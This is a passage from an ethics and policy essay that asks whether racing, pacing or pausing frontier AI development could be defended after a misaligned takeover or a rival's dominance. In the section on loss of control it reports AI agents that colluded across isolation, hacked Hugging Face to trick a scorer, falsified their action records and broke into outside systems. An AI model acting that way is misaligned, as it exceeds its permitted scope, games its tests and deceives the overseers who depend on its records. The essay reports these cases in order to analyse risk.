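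But a company can press for a coordinated slowdown whichever other option it chooses. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help because, they said, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. If they can do that, a company can't defend itself merely by saying it was waiting for a law.

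In November the head of Anthropic rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These are separate objections, and whether a pause is feasible depends on who is choosing. Anthropic can plainly pause on its own, and Amodei says it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but it can't stop anyone else. If a coordinated pause is infeasible mainly because everyone expects everyone else to refuse, companies that publicly call it infeasible make it a little harder to achieve.

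A government has more options. The United States could race by removing obstacles for its companies, limit their speed by law, or halt frontier development within its borders. Condon reports that in September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", although he had agreed with President Xi Jinping that week to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

No government can choose a global pause by itself either, but it can propose one. A global pause would be an option for a coalition of states. For the American government alone, it is a future that might follow from the proposal, if China agrees and keeps its word. The government also has to imagine futures in which China refuses, or agrees and cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused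 without making other countries comply, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A coalition could choose the pause itself, but its members would have more decisions to justify, including how to detect cheating, when to lift the restrictions, and whether they may use force against a state that never joined.

Karpf thinks that company heads should not be making these choices. He argues that Amodei is a poor choice to set the pace because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hypothetical retrospection can't settle this objection, because it can show that a company's decision was defensible but not that the company had the right to make it.

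### Six futures

Four futures come up again and again in the debate:

- In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing unintended goals take control from humans, and may kill everyone.
- In adversary dominance, a hostile or authoritarian rival gains decisive power through AI.
- In lost benefits, AI would have been safe, and the delay cost lives and prosperity.
- In a safe transition, very capable AI arrives and people stay safe and in control.

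Different options can lead to the same future. Racing could lead to a takeover, but so could a pause, even though its more obvious risk is lost benefits. After a unilateral pause, a rival might build the dangerous system instead. A coordinated pause could also lead to a takeover if one country cheated, or if the pause ended before anybody had learnt how to control such systems.

Adversary dominance is the outcome people usually cite against slowing down, but racing could also lead to it. Parrack argues that the American lead is illusory if China can steal the models or the secrets behind them, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Who counts as an adversary depends on who is choosing. For the American government it is mainly China, and for the Chinese government it would presumably be the United States. A coalition that included both would have to worry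 about an outsider or a member with a secret project.

Even racing could lead to lost benefits. For example, an accident that did little damage might frighten governments into a long ban on systems that would have been safe. On a smaller scale, Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Bostrom argues that no option is free of risk, because without superintelligence people will go on dying of disease and old age.

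A safe transition could follow any option except a pause that never ends. Someone who raced might reach one by luck, and as with the bridge that nobody reinforced, the good result would not show that the decision was right.

These four leave out some important possibilities. In one, the AI does what its owners want, and the winning company or government uses it to dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people might control superintelligence. This differs from adversary dominance because the winner is the decision-maker or someone on her side. A company that raced to keep such power from a dictator would have to explain why it should hold that power itself.

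Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That is true only until one competitor gets decisively ahead, which is what a racing company is trying to do. A coordinated pause could concentrate power too, since governments would be tracking chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, though they think the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule.

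The other missing future is war over AI. If a rival's AI threatened to make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country might attack before the rival could finish building it. Racing makes this more likely, but enforcing a pause could also start a war. The draft treaty would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project in a state that had broken the rules or never signed. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence in such a state to that of a mass nuclear exchange, so members could plausibly resort to force.

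The list could be longer. For instance, it has no future in which terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon. One could also divide the futures differently, which can change the verdict.

### When to look back, and who judges

Suppose an American president compares racing with a long pause by looking back from 2028. That is too early, as in Hansson's lottery example. If she raced, she may see new medicines and no AI takeover, but perhaps only because the systems are not yet capable of one. If she paused, she sees mainly what people have gone without.

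The viewpoints therefore need to be late enough for the slowest option to show its results and have the same date for every option. The draft treaty might last for decades, so 2060 would be a reasonable choice. The decision-maker could add an earlier date, such as 2035, as long as she uses it for every option.

Even on the same date, people in different futures may not know the same things. After a takeover, they know the AI was not safe. If a pause is still in force in 2060, nobody knows whether the AI would have been safe, because nobody has built it. Hansson wants the decision-maker to describe the futures she compares in the same respects where possible, so she has to fill in the missing fact. When she considers lost benefits, she imagines learning that the AI would have been safe. Under the information constraint, she still can't use that imagined discovery as an argument against the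 pause.

After extinction, the hypothetical evaluator, the imaginary judge from Hansson's footnote, has to take the decision-maker's place. Hansson allows this whenever she is "no longer present as a capable reasoner", which can happen while she is still alive. A president would not be a capable reasoner if she survived a takeover but believed whatever the AI systems told her, or if a victorious dictator had indoctrinated her.

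The evaluator applies the decision-maker's own moral standards rather than neutral ones. It will count the deaths of people alive now if she cares only about them, and will also count everyone who will never be born if she cares about future generations too. Bostrom calls these the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives, and the choice between them can affect how much risk seems acceptable.

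Using an imaginary evaluator also weakens the exercise, because it gives up some of the realism that Hansson values. A disembodied judge on an empty planet is easier to dismiss than a person who asks why you did it. The decision-maker could compensate by adding a viewpoint shortly before extinction, when people are still alive but can no longer prevent it. She would then have to justify her choice to them.

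### The hardest future for each option

Racing would surely be hardest to defend after a misaligned takeover, because the decision-maker knew of the danger and hurried anyway. Continuing is probably also hardest to defend then, though a company could at least say it had not set the pace. Pacing and a unilateral pause are probably hardest to defend if an adversary becomes dominant, since the decision-maker gave up some or all of a lead she could have kept. A coordinated pause is less open to that criticism because the main rivals stop too. Its members would find it hardest to answer people whose relatives died waiting for a cure that AI could have provided.

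These are starting points, and some are debatable. A government that slowed its companies only slightly might find a takeover harder to explain than a rival's victory, and so might a coalition that paused for six months and then resumed with nothing solved.

In the grid below, the American government is the decision-maker in every row except the last, where only a coalition can choose. "Hardest" marks where to test an option first and does not mean that it fails there. Empty cells have no verdict yet.

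| Option | Misaligned takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Domination by the winner | War over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Hardest | | | | | |
| Continuing | Hardest | | | | | |
| Pacing | | Hardest | | | | |
| Unilateral pause | | Hardest | | | | |
| Coordinated pause | | | Hardest | | | |

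## Could racing be defended after a misaligned takeover?

Suppose that in December 2026 somebody decides to race. She might be the American president, removing obstacles for AI companies, or the head of one of those companies. Five years later, AI systems that nobody can switch off have taken control of power grids, banks and the armed forces. Most people are still alive but don't expect to be for long, and they want to know why she raced.

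The takeover alone doesn't prove that she decided wrongly. Under the information constraint, she has to answer only for what she knew in December 2026 or could have found out by then with reasonable effort, though she could have found out quite a lot.

### What she knew about loss of control

The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had been testing its agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and many agents were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the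 scorer worked.

The damage was small, but the agents' conduct was alarming. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. Others worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so some of the figures may be wrong. Such errors would hardly help the racer, since nobody disputes that the attack happened.

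In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models. In each, a Claude model had been told that its hacking exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had put it on the real internet, where it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence around them in ways that justified carrying on. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide anything, and no goal beyond the exercise. These incidents were far from a plan to seize power, but Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

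A configuration error can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Amodei thought that a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, even with no worse intentions than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, which makes it harder for a racer at another company to dismiss the attack as OpenAI's problem.

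### What the estimates were worth

She had also heard numerical estimates of the danger. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and reports his view that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

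Other researchers backed the warning. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential AI safety paper with Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called an estimate of 10% not unreasonable.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several more estimates, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers.

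| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or something similar |

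These people were not all estimating the same thing. Amodei's 25% figure from September 2025, for example, included severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as loss of control, according to The Washington Times (2026). His estimate for a misaligned takeover alone must have been lower.

Sceptics doubt that such numbers mean anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls each of them "a hunch with a percent sign". Insurers can work out the odds of a plane crash from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is nothing to count. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the forecasters have no special evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Averaging the hunches doesn't help either. In a forecasting exercise in late 2022, the answers in nearly every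 group ran from 0% to about 75%. (Shendruk slightly misreports Hubinger, whose ten years she ends in 2030.)

The sceptics seem to be right about estimates of the probability of a takeover. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". But this doesn't help the racer much, because if nobody could estimate the probability, she couldn't have known that it was low.

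Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. This may well be true, but it doesn't justify racing, which would do nothing to reduce those harms.

### "I thought the risk was small"

The racer's simplest defence is that she thought a takeover was very unlikely. Hansson thought a similar belief about fire might excuse the factory owner for not buying sprinklers. If the racer had good reason to believe the probability was low enough, f(racing, takeover) could be close to zero.

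In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers how low the risk of catastrophe would have to be to be acceptable. He argues that nobody should object to a new AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the model would kill 8,000 people on average (8 billion × 0.000001). Häggström takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a notoriously unreliable way to reach moral conclusions.

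The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI. His own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately. Companies that race release models often, and if every release had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

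So the racer would need evidence that the risk was well below 2%. She could cite Hubinger, who said the risk from existing models was "low", as GDN Online reports. She could also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which said current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But both statements were about existing models, and she was deciding to build far more capable ones as fast as possible, which were the models that worried Hubinger.

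Safety tests wouldn't have given her much evidence either. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model might deceive its testers. He goes too far in calling testing strictly useless, because a test can reveal a danger even if passing it doesn't prove safety. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour that surprised it. Still, that surprise supports his view that companies should have to show the risk is small before they release a model, and that they haven't done so.

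A better reason for optimism is that people usually fix the problems of a new technology as they appear. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this the best sceptical reply, although he doesn't think it will hold for long. He counts thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame, though asbestos and leaded petrol did a lot of harm before anyone dealt with them. As a small example, when Anthropic recreated the worst of its four incidents in a simulation, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

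Nielsen objects that AI may improve too quickly for institutions to adapt. This is especially awkward for the racer, because she was trying to speed up that improvement. Someone who expects people to find and fix the faults in time has a reason to leave them enough time.

A sincere sceptic who had studied the incidents and had specific reasons to think they would not get worse might still have a partial excuse, but the head of a company whose own safety staff had put the risk of extinction above 10% would not. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's statement as a threat. That is unfair to Hubinger, who was trying to warn people, but it gives some idea of how survivors would react to a company admitting that it knew the risk and carried on.

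### "The experts disagreed"

The racer could still appeal to experts' disagreement about the risk. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considered an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Yampolskiy considered it nearly certain. Hansson holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of permissible acts, as it did for the doctor choosing between two drugs. Nielsen also thinks the disagreement is mostly sincere and not explained by people's incentives, since even those who expect to get rich from AI want to stay alive.

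Suppose two engineers tell a mayor that a dam will hold and two others tell her it will burst. If she leaves everybody in the valley and the dam bursts, she can't defend her decision by saying that the engineers disagreed. She would have to explain why it would have been so bad to move people out until somebody had inspected the dam. She might have an answer, such as a blizzard that made the roads more dangerous than the dam, but then her defence would be the blizzard, and the engineers' disagreement would add little to it.

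The racer could have investigated the risk before going ahead, just as a dam's owner can have it inspected. Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is even roughly right, she could have reduced much of her uncertainty by going more slowly. That uncertainty makes her less blameworthy than someone who knew that the risk was 10%, but it doesn't explain why she was in a hurry.

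### "Somebody else would have built it"

Häggström quotes Sam Altman saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". If Altman is right, the racer could say that her restraint would have changed who caused the takeover but not whether it happened.

This would be a fairly good defence if a rival had been about to build the same system in the same month with the same flaws. But she would need to have had good reason to believe that, and in particular that her own pace didn't affect anyone else's. That is implausible for a company or country near the front, because the others were racing partly to catch up with her. Martin noted that the heads of three rival companies had even backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may not have meant it, and the agreement bound nobody, but if she never tested their offer, she can't say she knew they would refuse.

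The industry's history is a reason to be wary of this defence. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could argue that somebody else would build it anyway, and the next group could then make the same argument about them. Häggström thinks this reasoning helps explain the race but doesn't excuse it, and he compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

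Even if a takeover was bound to happen, its timing mattered. If racing brought it forward by two years, everybody lost two years of life, and researchers lost two years in which they might have found a way to prevent it.

A racer might claim more modestly that somebody had to be at the front and she would be more careful than the alternatives. Amodei says something like this about Anthropic, arguing that not building AI may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he adds that "building it too fast is reckless". His argument therefore supports taking part and opposes racing. A racer can't claim she deserved to lead because of her precautions if she dropped every precaution that would have let a rival overtake her.

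### "Losing to a rival would have been as bad"

The racer could also say she was trying to prevent adversary dominance. If she had slowed down, she might argue, a hostile government could have developed advanced AI first, and people would now be asking her why she had let that happen.

A worldwide dictatorship might be almost as bad as extinction, particularly if AI made it permanent. But most people living under dictatorships would rather be alive than dead, and dictatorships sometimes end. If extinction is worse, the racer has to show that racing made a rival's victory less likely by more than it made a takeover more likely. If she thinks the two are equally bad, she still has to show that racing reduced the total danger.

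Racing would have reduced the danger from a rival only if the racer could control what she built. In a misaligned takeover neither side wins, however far ahead one of them was. Häggström complains that people who bring up China tend to forget that its leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That gives the two governments a common interest in avoiding a takeover, which a racer would be disregarding, though they might still have been unable to agree on a slower pace.

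This is the most likely of her five defences to succeed. Suppose she had strong evidence that a slower America would soon lose to a ruthless rival, which would then build the same dangerous systems with less care. Then every option would have exposed people to something terrible, and she could say that hers was no worse than the others. Whether she had such evidence depends largely on the size of the American lead and how much of it America would lose by slowing down.

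### "It was worth the gamble"

Finally, the racer could say that the potential benefits were large enough to justify the risk. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and a racer might say that she was trying to spare millions of other families the same loss. Aaronson adds that AI might save people from the many other dangers that threaten humanity.

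These are arguments for building advanced AI at some point. To justify racing, she has to show that getting the benefits sooner was worth the additional risk. Häggström opens his paper with a comparison that illustrates this. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that would kill everyone in the car. Häggström says any sane passenger would politely decline.

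He then applies the comparison to Altman, who at the time was about to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody has reliable odds for AI, that both the possible gains and the possible losses are vastly greater, and that the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks that all three differences mean Altman should be even more cautious than the driver. That seems right about asking, but less clear about the stakes. Someone who dies a year before the cure for her cancer has lost much more than five minutes. For very ill people, the comparison makes racing look worse than it is. (Bostrom has tried to calculate how much delay would be worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.)

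The comparison is fairer for most other people. A healthy thirty-year-old would lose everything in a takeover, and would probably gain little from having a cure in 2032 instead of 2036.

The racer also stood to gain a great deal of money or power if the gamble succeeded. Hansson says it makes a significant moral difference whether I risk my own life or someone else's "in order to earn a fortune for myself". The racer was in danger herself, as the taxi driver would have been, but so were eight billion people who owned no shares in her company.

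### The people who never agreed

Ordinary morality doesn't let one person inflict even a small loss on another, against her wish, to make a larger gain for himself. Hansson extends this to risk, arguing that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm, for example to their health or property. Sufficiently strong reasons can override a prima facie right.

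It must be possible to override a right against risk fairly often, or nobody could drive a car or light a fire. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) makes the same point against any such right that has no exceptions, and instead defends a right not to have others impose risks "without sufficient reasons". It is hard to say which reasons are sufficient. Risk analysts usually justify a risk by saying that it is too small to worry about, or that its benefits to society outweigh it. Hansson rejects both answers because they ignore who bears the risk and who gets the benefits.

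Hansson considers a test from negligence law, which is whether an average person would take a precaution if she bore all its burdens and got all its benefits. As Axios points out, almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug. If the danger from AI were anywhere near that high, racing would fail the test, except perhaps for people who were already dying. Hansson thinks even this test is too lenient, because people who are more cautious than average shouldn't have to run whatever risks the average person would accept.

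Hansson's own answer is reciprocity. Other people endanger me by driving, and in return I may endanger them by driving. If I don't own a car, I might have an old wood stove that pollutes my neighbours' air more than theirs pollutes mine. On the whole, each of us is better off than if nobody could do any of these things. He concludes that one person may expose another to a risk when doing so is part of a shared practice of taking risks that leaves the exposed person better off.

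Could racing be part of such a system? A farmer in Kenya can't expose the head of an AI company to anything like the danger that he exposes her to. But Hansson lets people exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so it might be enough if she got cheap medicine and better harvests from AI. But nobody has promised her these benefits. Racing exposed her to a takeover automatically, while the racer only hoped that the benefits would reach her.

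Another problem with the driving comparison is that the alternatives differ. I accept other people's driving because the realistic alternative is a world in which I can't drive either. The alternative to racing is a world in which AI arrives somewhat later, and the farmer would get most of the same benefits with, presumably, less danger. So even if AI development as a whole is to her advantage, racing may not be. Racing could still be to the advantage of someone who is eighty-five or seriously ill, but Hansson's criterion applies to each person separately, so that person's gain can't justify exposing the farmer to the danger.

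A racer could avoid much of this argument by getting people's consent. Häggström admits that the medical notion of informed consent doesn't work for a project that affects everybody. If each person had a veto, nobody could undertake any large project, and most of the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Without a veto, nobody could opt out, so Hansson would object to calling it informed consent.

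Häggström asks instead for democratically legitimate collective consent. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaign and voters understand them, though he doesn't propose a referendum on each new model. In August 2025 he saw no such elections. He also points to polls suggesting that a majority in the West would like to slow down. A racer who knew of such polls could hardly claim that people had silently agreed with her.

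American voters can't consent on behalf of the Kenyan farmer, even in a perfect election. Häggström hopes that binding international agreements will follow regulation in the United States. Such agreements would come closer to getting everyone's consent, although many of the governments that might sign them don't represent their own people.

The racer can reply that any pace she chose would have put someone at risk without their consent. Nobody asked the sick whether they would mind waiting for a cure, or the Taiwanese whether they would mind a stronger China. She is right, so lack of consent can't rule out racing unless it also rules out pausing.

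But the objection counts more heavily against racing than against going slower. Hansson's principle concerns risks that come from other people's actions, and a company that develops AI slowly does not cause anyone's cancer. (A government that forbids a company to develop a cure is a harder case, because it actively prevents something.) A slower pace also leaves more time to ask people. If voters decide in 2028 that they want to go faster, their government can speed up, whereas they can't do anything if they decide after a takeover that they would rather have gone slower. Speeding up later would be too late for people who died in the meantime, but everyone else would still have a chance to benefit.

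From the takeover viewpoint, f(racing, takeover) is therefore well above zero unless the racer's argument about a rival succeeds. The president has a somewhat better claim to that argument than the company head, because voters elected her and protecting them from hostile powers is part of her job. Neither can defend racing by arguing that the odds were uncertain or the cures were wonderful.

### The racer who gets away with it

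Now suppose there is no takeover. The same woman makes the same decision in December 2026 for the same reasons, and by 2031 AI is curing diseases and doing what people ask. Newspapers praise her courage. Does the good outcome mean she was right?

Häggström describes a real case of this kind. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so it is better evidence of what remained unsettled than of what anyone had read before the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but Häggström thinks what matters is that the people in charge of the test didn't know that.

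The information constraint leads to the same conclusion. Neither the racer nor her critics can use the outcome as an argument, whether it was a takeover or a safe transition. In both futures she has to give the reasons she had in 2026, and if they weren't good enough for the survivors of a takeover, they aren't good enough after a safe transition either.

It is less obvious what the lucky racer did wrong, since she harmed nobody. Steigleder discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that a risk is not itself a harm. When we say that a toxin gives a worker a 25% chance of lung disease, we are mostly admitting that we don't know whether he is one of the people it will make ill. If he isn't, on Perry's view the toxin has done nothing to him. Yet Perry also thinks that exposing him to it can violate his rights. The racer is in the same position as the worker's employer. It may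 turn out that her AI was never going to take over, but she treated other people's lives as hers to risk before she could know that.

Success can still be evidence about her reasons. If the AI turned out to be safe for exactly the reasons she gave in 2026, she may have understood it better than her critics did, and they should reconsider her arguments. She might, for example, have had results from her own laboratory that nobody outside had seen. She would then have been justified all along, and the good outcome would only have helped others see that. A racer who had merely hoped for the best would have no such reasons to point to.

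It would take some effort to tell whether a racer had decided well or had just been lucky, and after a safe transition hardly anyone would have a reason to try. Investigations usually follow disasters, so a lucky racer would probably keep her reputation, and the next person with a dangerous technology would learn from her that hurrying is rewarded.

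## Could slowing down be defended after a rival's dominance?

The racer's best argument was that a slower America would have lost to a ruthless rival. So suppose another president slows American companies down in December 2026, and the rival wins. By 2035 the Chinese government has AI systems that can shut down any power grid or bank in the world, and other governments do as Beijing tells them. Taiwan surrendered without a fight. Americans are careful about what they write, because a Chinese system reads all of it, and they want to know why the president gave up the lead.

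### The case against her

The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, made the accusation nine years in advance. He feared that Americans would panic, slow down and lose to China, and he thought that falling behind in AI would be far worse than falling behind the Soviet Union in the Cold War. His reason came from Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could always build more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may find its rival improving too fast to catch, which Brose calls "losing a lead that is never recoverable".

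Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, and supplying the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everybody else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, according to Leavy, who reports three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

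The strongest accusation is that she had fair warning, led by only a few months, and permanently gave up that lead. She can't dispute the warning, since Trump and Johnson had raised the danger in public, as had Amodei, who wanted the slowdown. She can answer that she was trying to prevent a takeover, because Hansson lets her refer to futures that didn't happen. But the strength of that answer depends on her reasons for thinking she could slow down without losing.

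### A small lead and a large one

Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Brookings puts the gap at several months or more. The gap looks smaller on tests. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found an overall performance gap of 2.7%, and analysts at JPMorgan who thought the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had "landed close to the US capability frontier". These findings are compatible, because a model released six months later can still score nearly as well. They also leave out anything that companies in either country have built but not released.

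The lead in compute, the computing power that AI chips supply, is much larger. Parrack puts it at about 9 to 1 and Wang at roughly 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China keeps up by giving a few important projects enough chips to train competitive models, but this leaves too few for many companies to work at the frontier or for AI to spread as widely.

The accusation is right that the lead in models was only months. A president who slows research uses up that lead but keeps the chips.

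### Pausing alone

If she halts frontier development for a year and China carries on, she loses a lead of six to nine months before she restarts, unless China slows down because it has nothing new to copy. Even josefely (2026), a blogger who wants to make a slowdown possible, argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral one doesn't work. She could point out that voters were on her side, since 64% of American adults in an October poll cited by josefely said AI was developing too fast, but people can want slower AI without wanting China to win.

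Her chance of catching up after the pause would have depended on how much China's better models sped up its research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good (the gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't do everything in parallel). If China's better models made its research one and a half times as fast, the Americans would still be faster and would eventually catch up. If they made it two and a half times as fast, the Americans would fall further behind every month, as Brose fears. Nobody seems to know which is closer to the truth.

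Recent history is some evidence against Brose's argument. The United States has had better models and more chips, so if a lead compounded as strongly as Brose suggests, China should have fallen far behind. Instead, the gap narrowed, according to the Stanford figures. But China may have kept up by copying, and the compounding may have become strong only this year.

A long unilateral pause is therefore hard to defend from this viewpoint. To defend one, she would need evidence that the next models were very likely to escape control, making the loss of the lead the lesser danger. A pause of a few weeks, like those OpenAI took on its own, would give up so little of the lead that nobody could plausibly blame it for China's victory.

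### Slowing down without stopping

Parrack argues that the United States has room to pace its development because its main advantage is in compute, where its lead amounts to years. By his figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed. An American company could therefore give up much of its research compute without falling behind.

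How much of its lead a company could lose by slowing down depends on the plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies move compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In their example, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%, a cut by a factor of 3.3. An American company would then have about as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart (3.5 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.1) and keep its lead. With a 15% cap, it would work at about nine-tenths of the Chinese speed and lose a little over a month of its lead each year.

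This calculation combines two sets of rough estimates and assumes that Chinese companies also devote about 66% of their compute to improving capabilities. Still, it shows how much pacing differs from a pause. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI's self-improvement by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to spend it preparing something more durable.

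Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in a single laboratory. Some older figures in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggest that it could. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5–10%, but China as a whole had about 15%, so a project with two-thirds of China's chips would have had as much compute as OpenAI. China could do this whether or not America slowed down. But a company under a cap couldn't speed up in response, so she would have needed a quick way to lift the cap.

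Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smugglers evade them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how American compute will compare with what Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad.

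| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China makes few chips | Ratio in 2030 if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American compute | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group expects something between the two policies. If the national ratio fell from 7 to 3 and a single company's advantage shrank in proportion, that advantage would drop from 3.5 to 1.5. The 20% cap, which preserved the American lead in 2027, would then leave American researchers working at about two-thirds of the Chinese speed. So pacing is easier to defend for the next year or two than for the whole decade. It is also easier to defend if the president enforces the controls, because she would struggle to justify either capping American companies or selling their best chips to China if she did both.

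The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, for instance if China had a secret model better than anything it had released. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else, since (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17. If four American companies each matched it separately, America would have 14 times as much. These numbers are reassuring if the models are equally good, but less so if China's is better, because nine defenders may all miss a weakness that one better attacker can see.

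### From better models to domination

She could also argue that she had no reason to expect a lead in models to give a country power over others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications, and any power over another country would come from applications such as weapons and manufacturing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the assumption that whoever first builds human-level AI wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when a country also needs factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies.

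This helps her less than it might seem to. Experts disagree about whether fully automated AI research would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have effects that build up gradually. A president who slowed down can't treat that disagreement as evidence that domination was unlikely, just as the racer couldn't treat it as evidence that a takeover was unlikely. China's factories don't help her either, since they might let China dominate with models slightly worse than America's.

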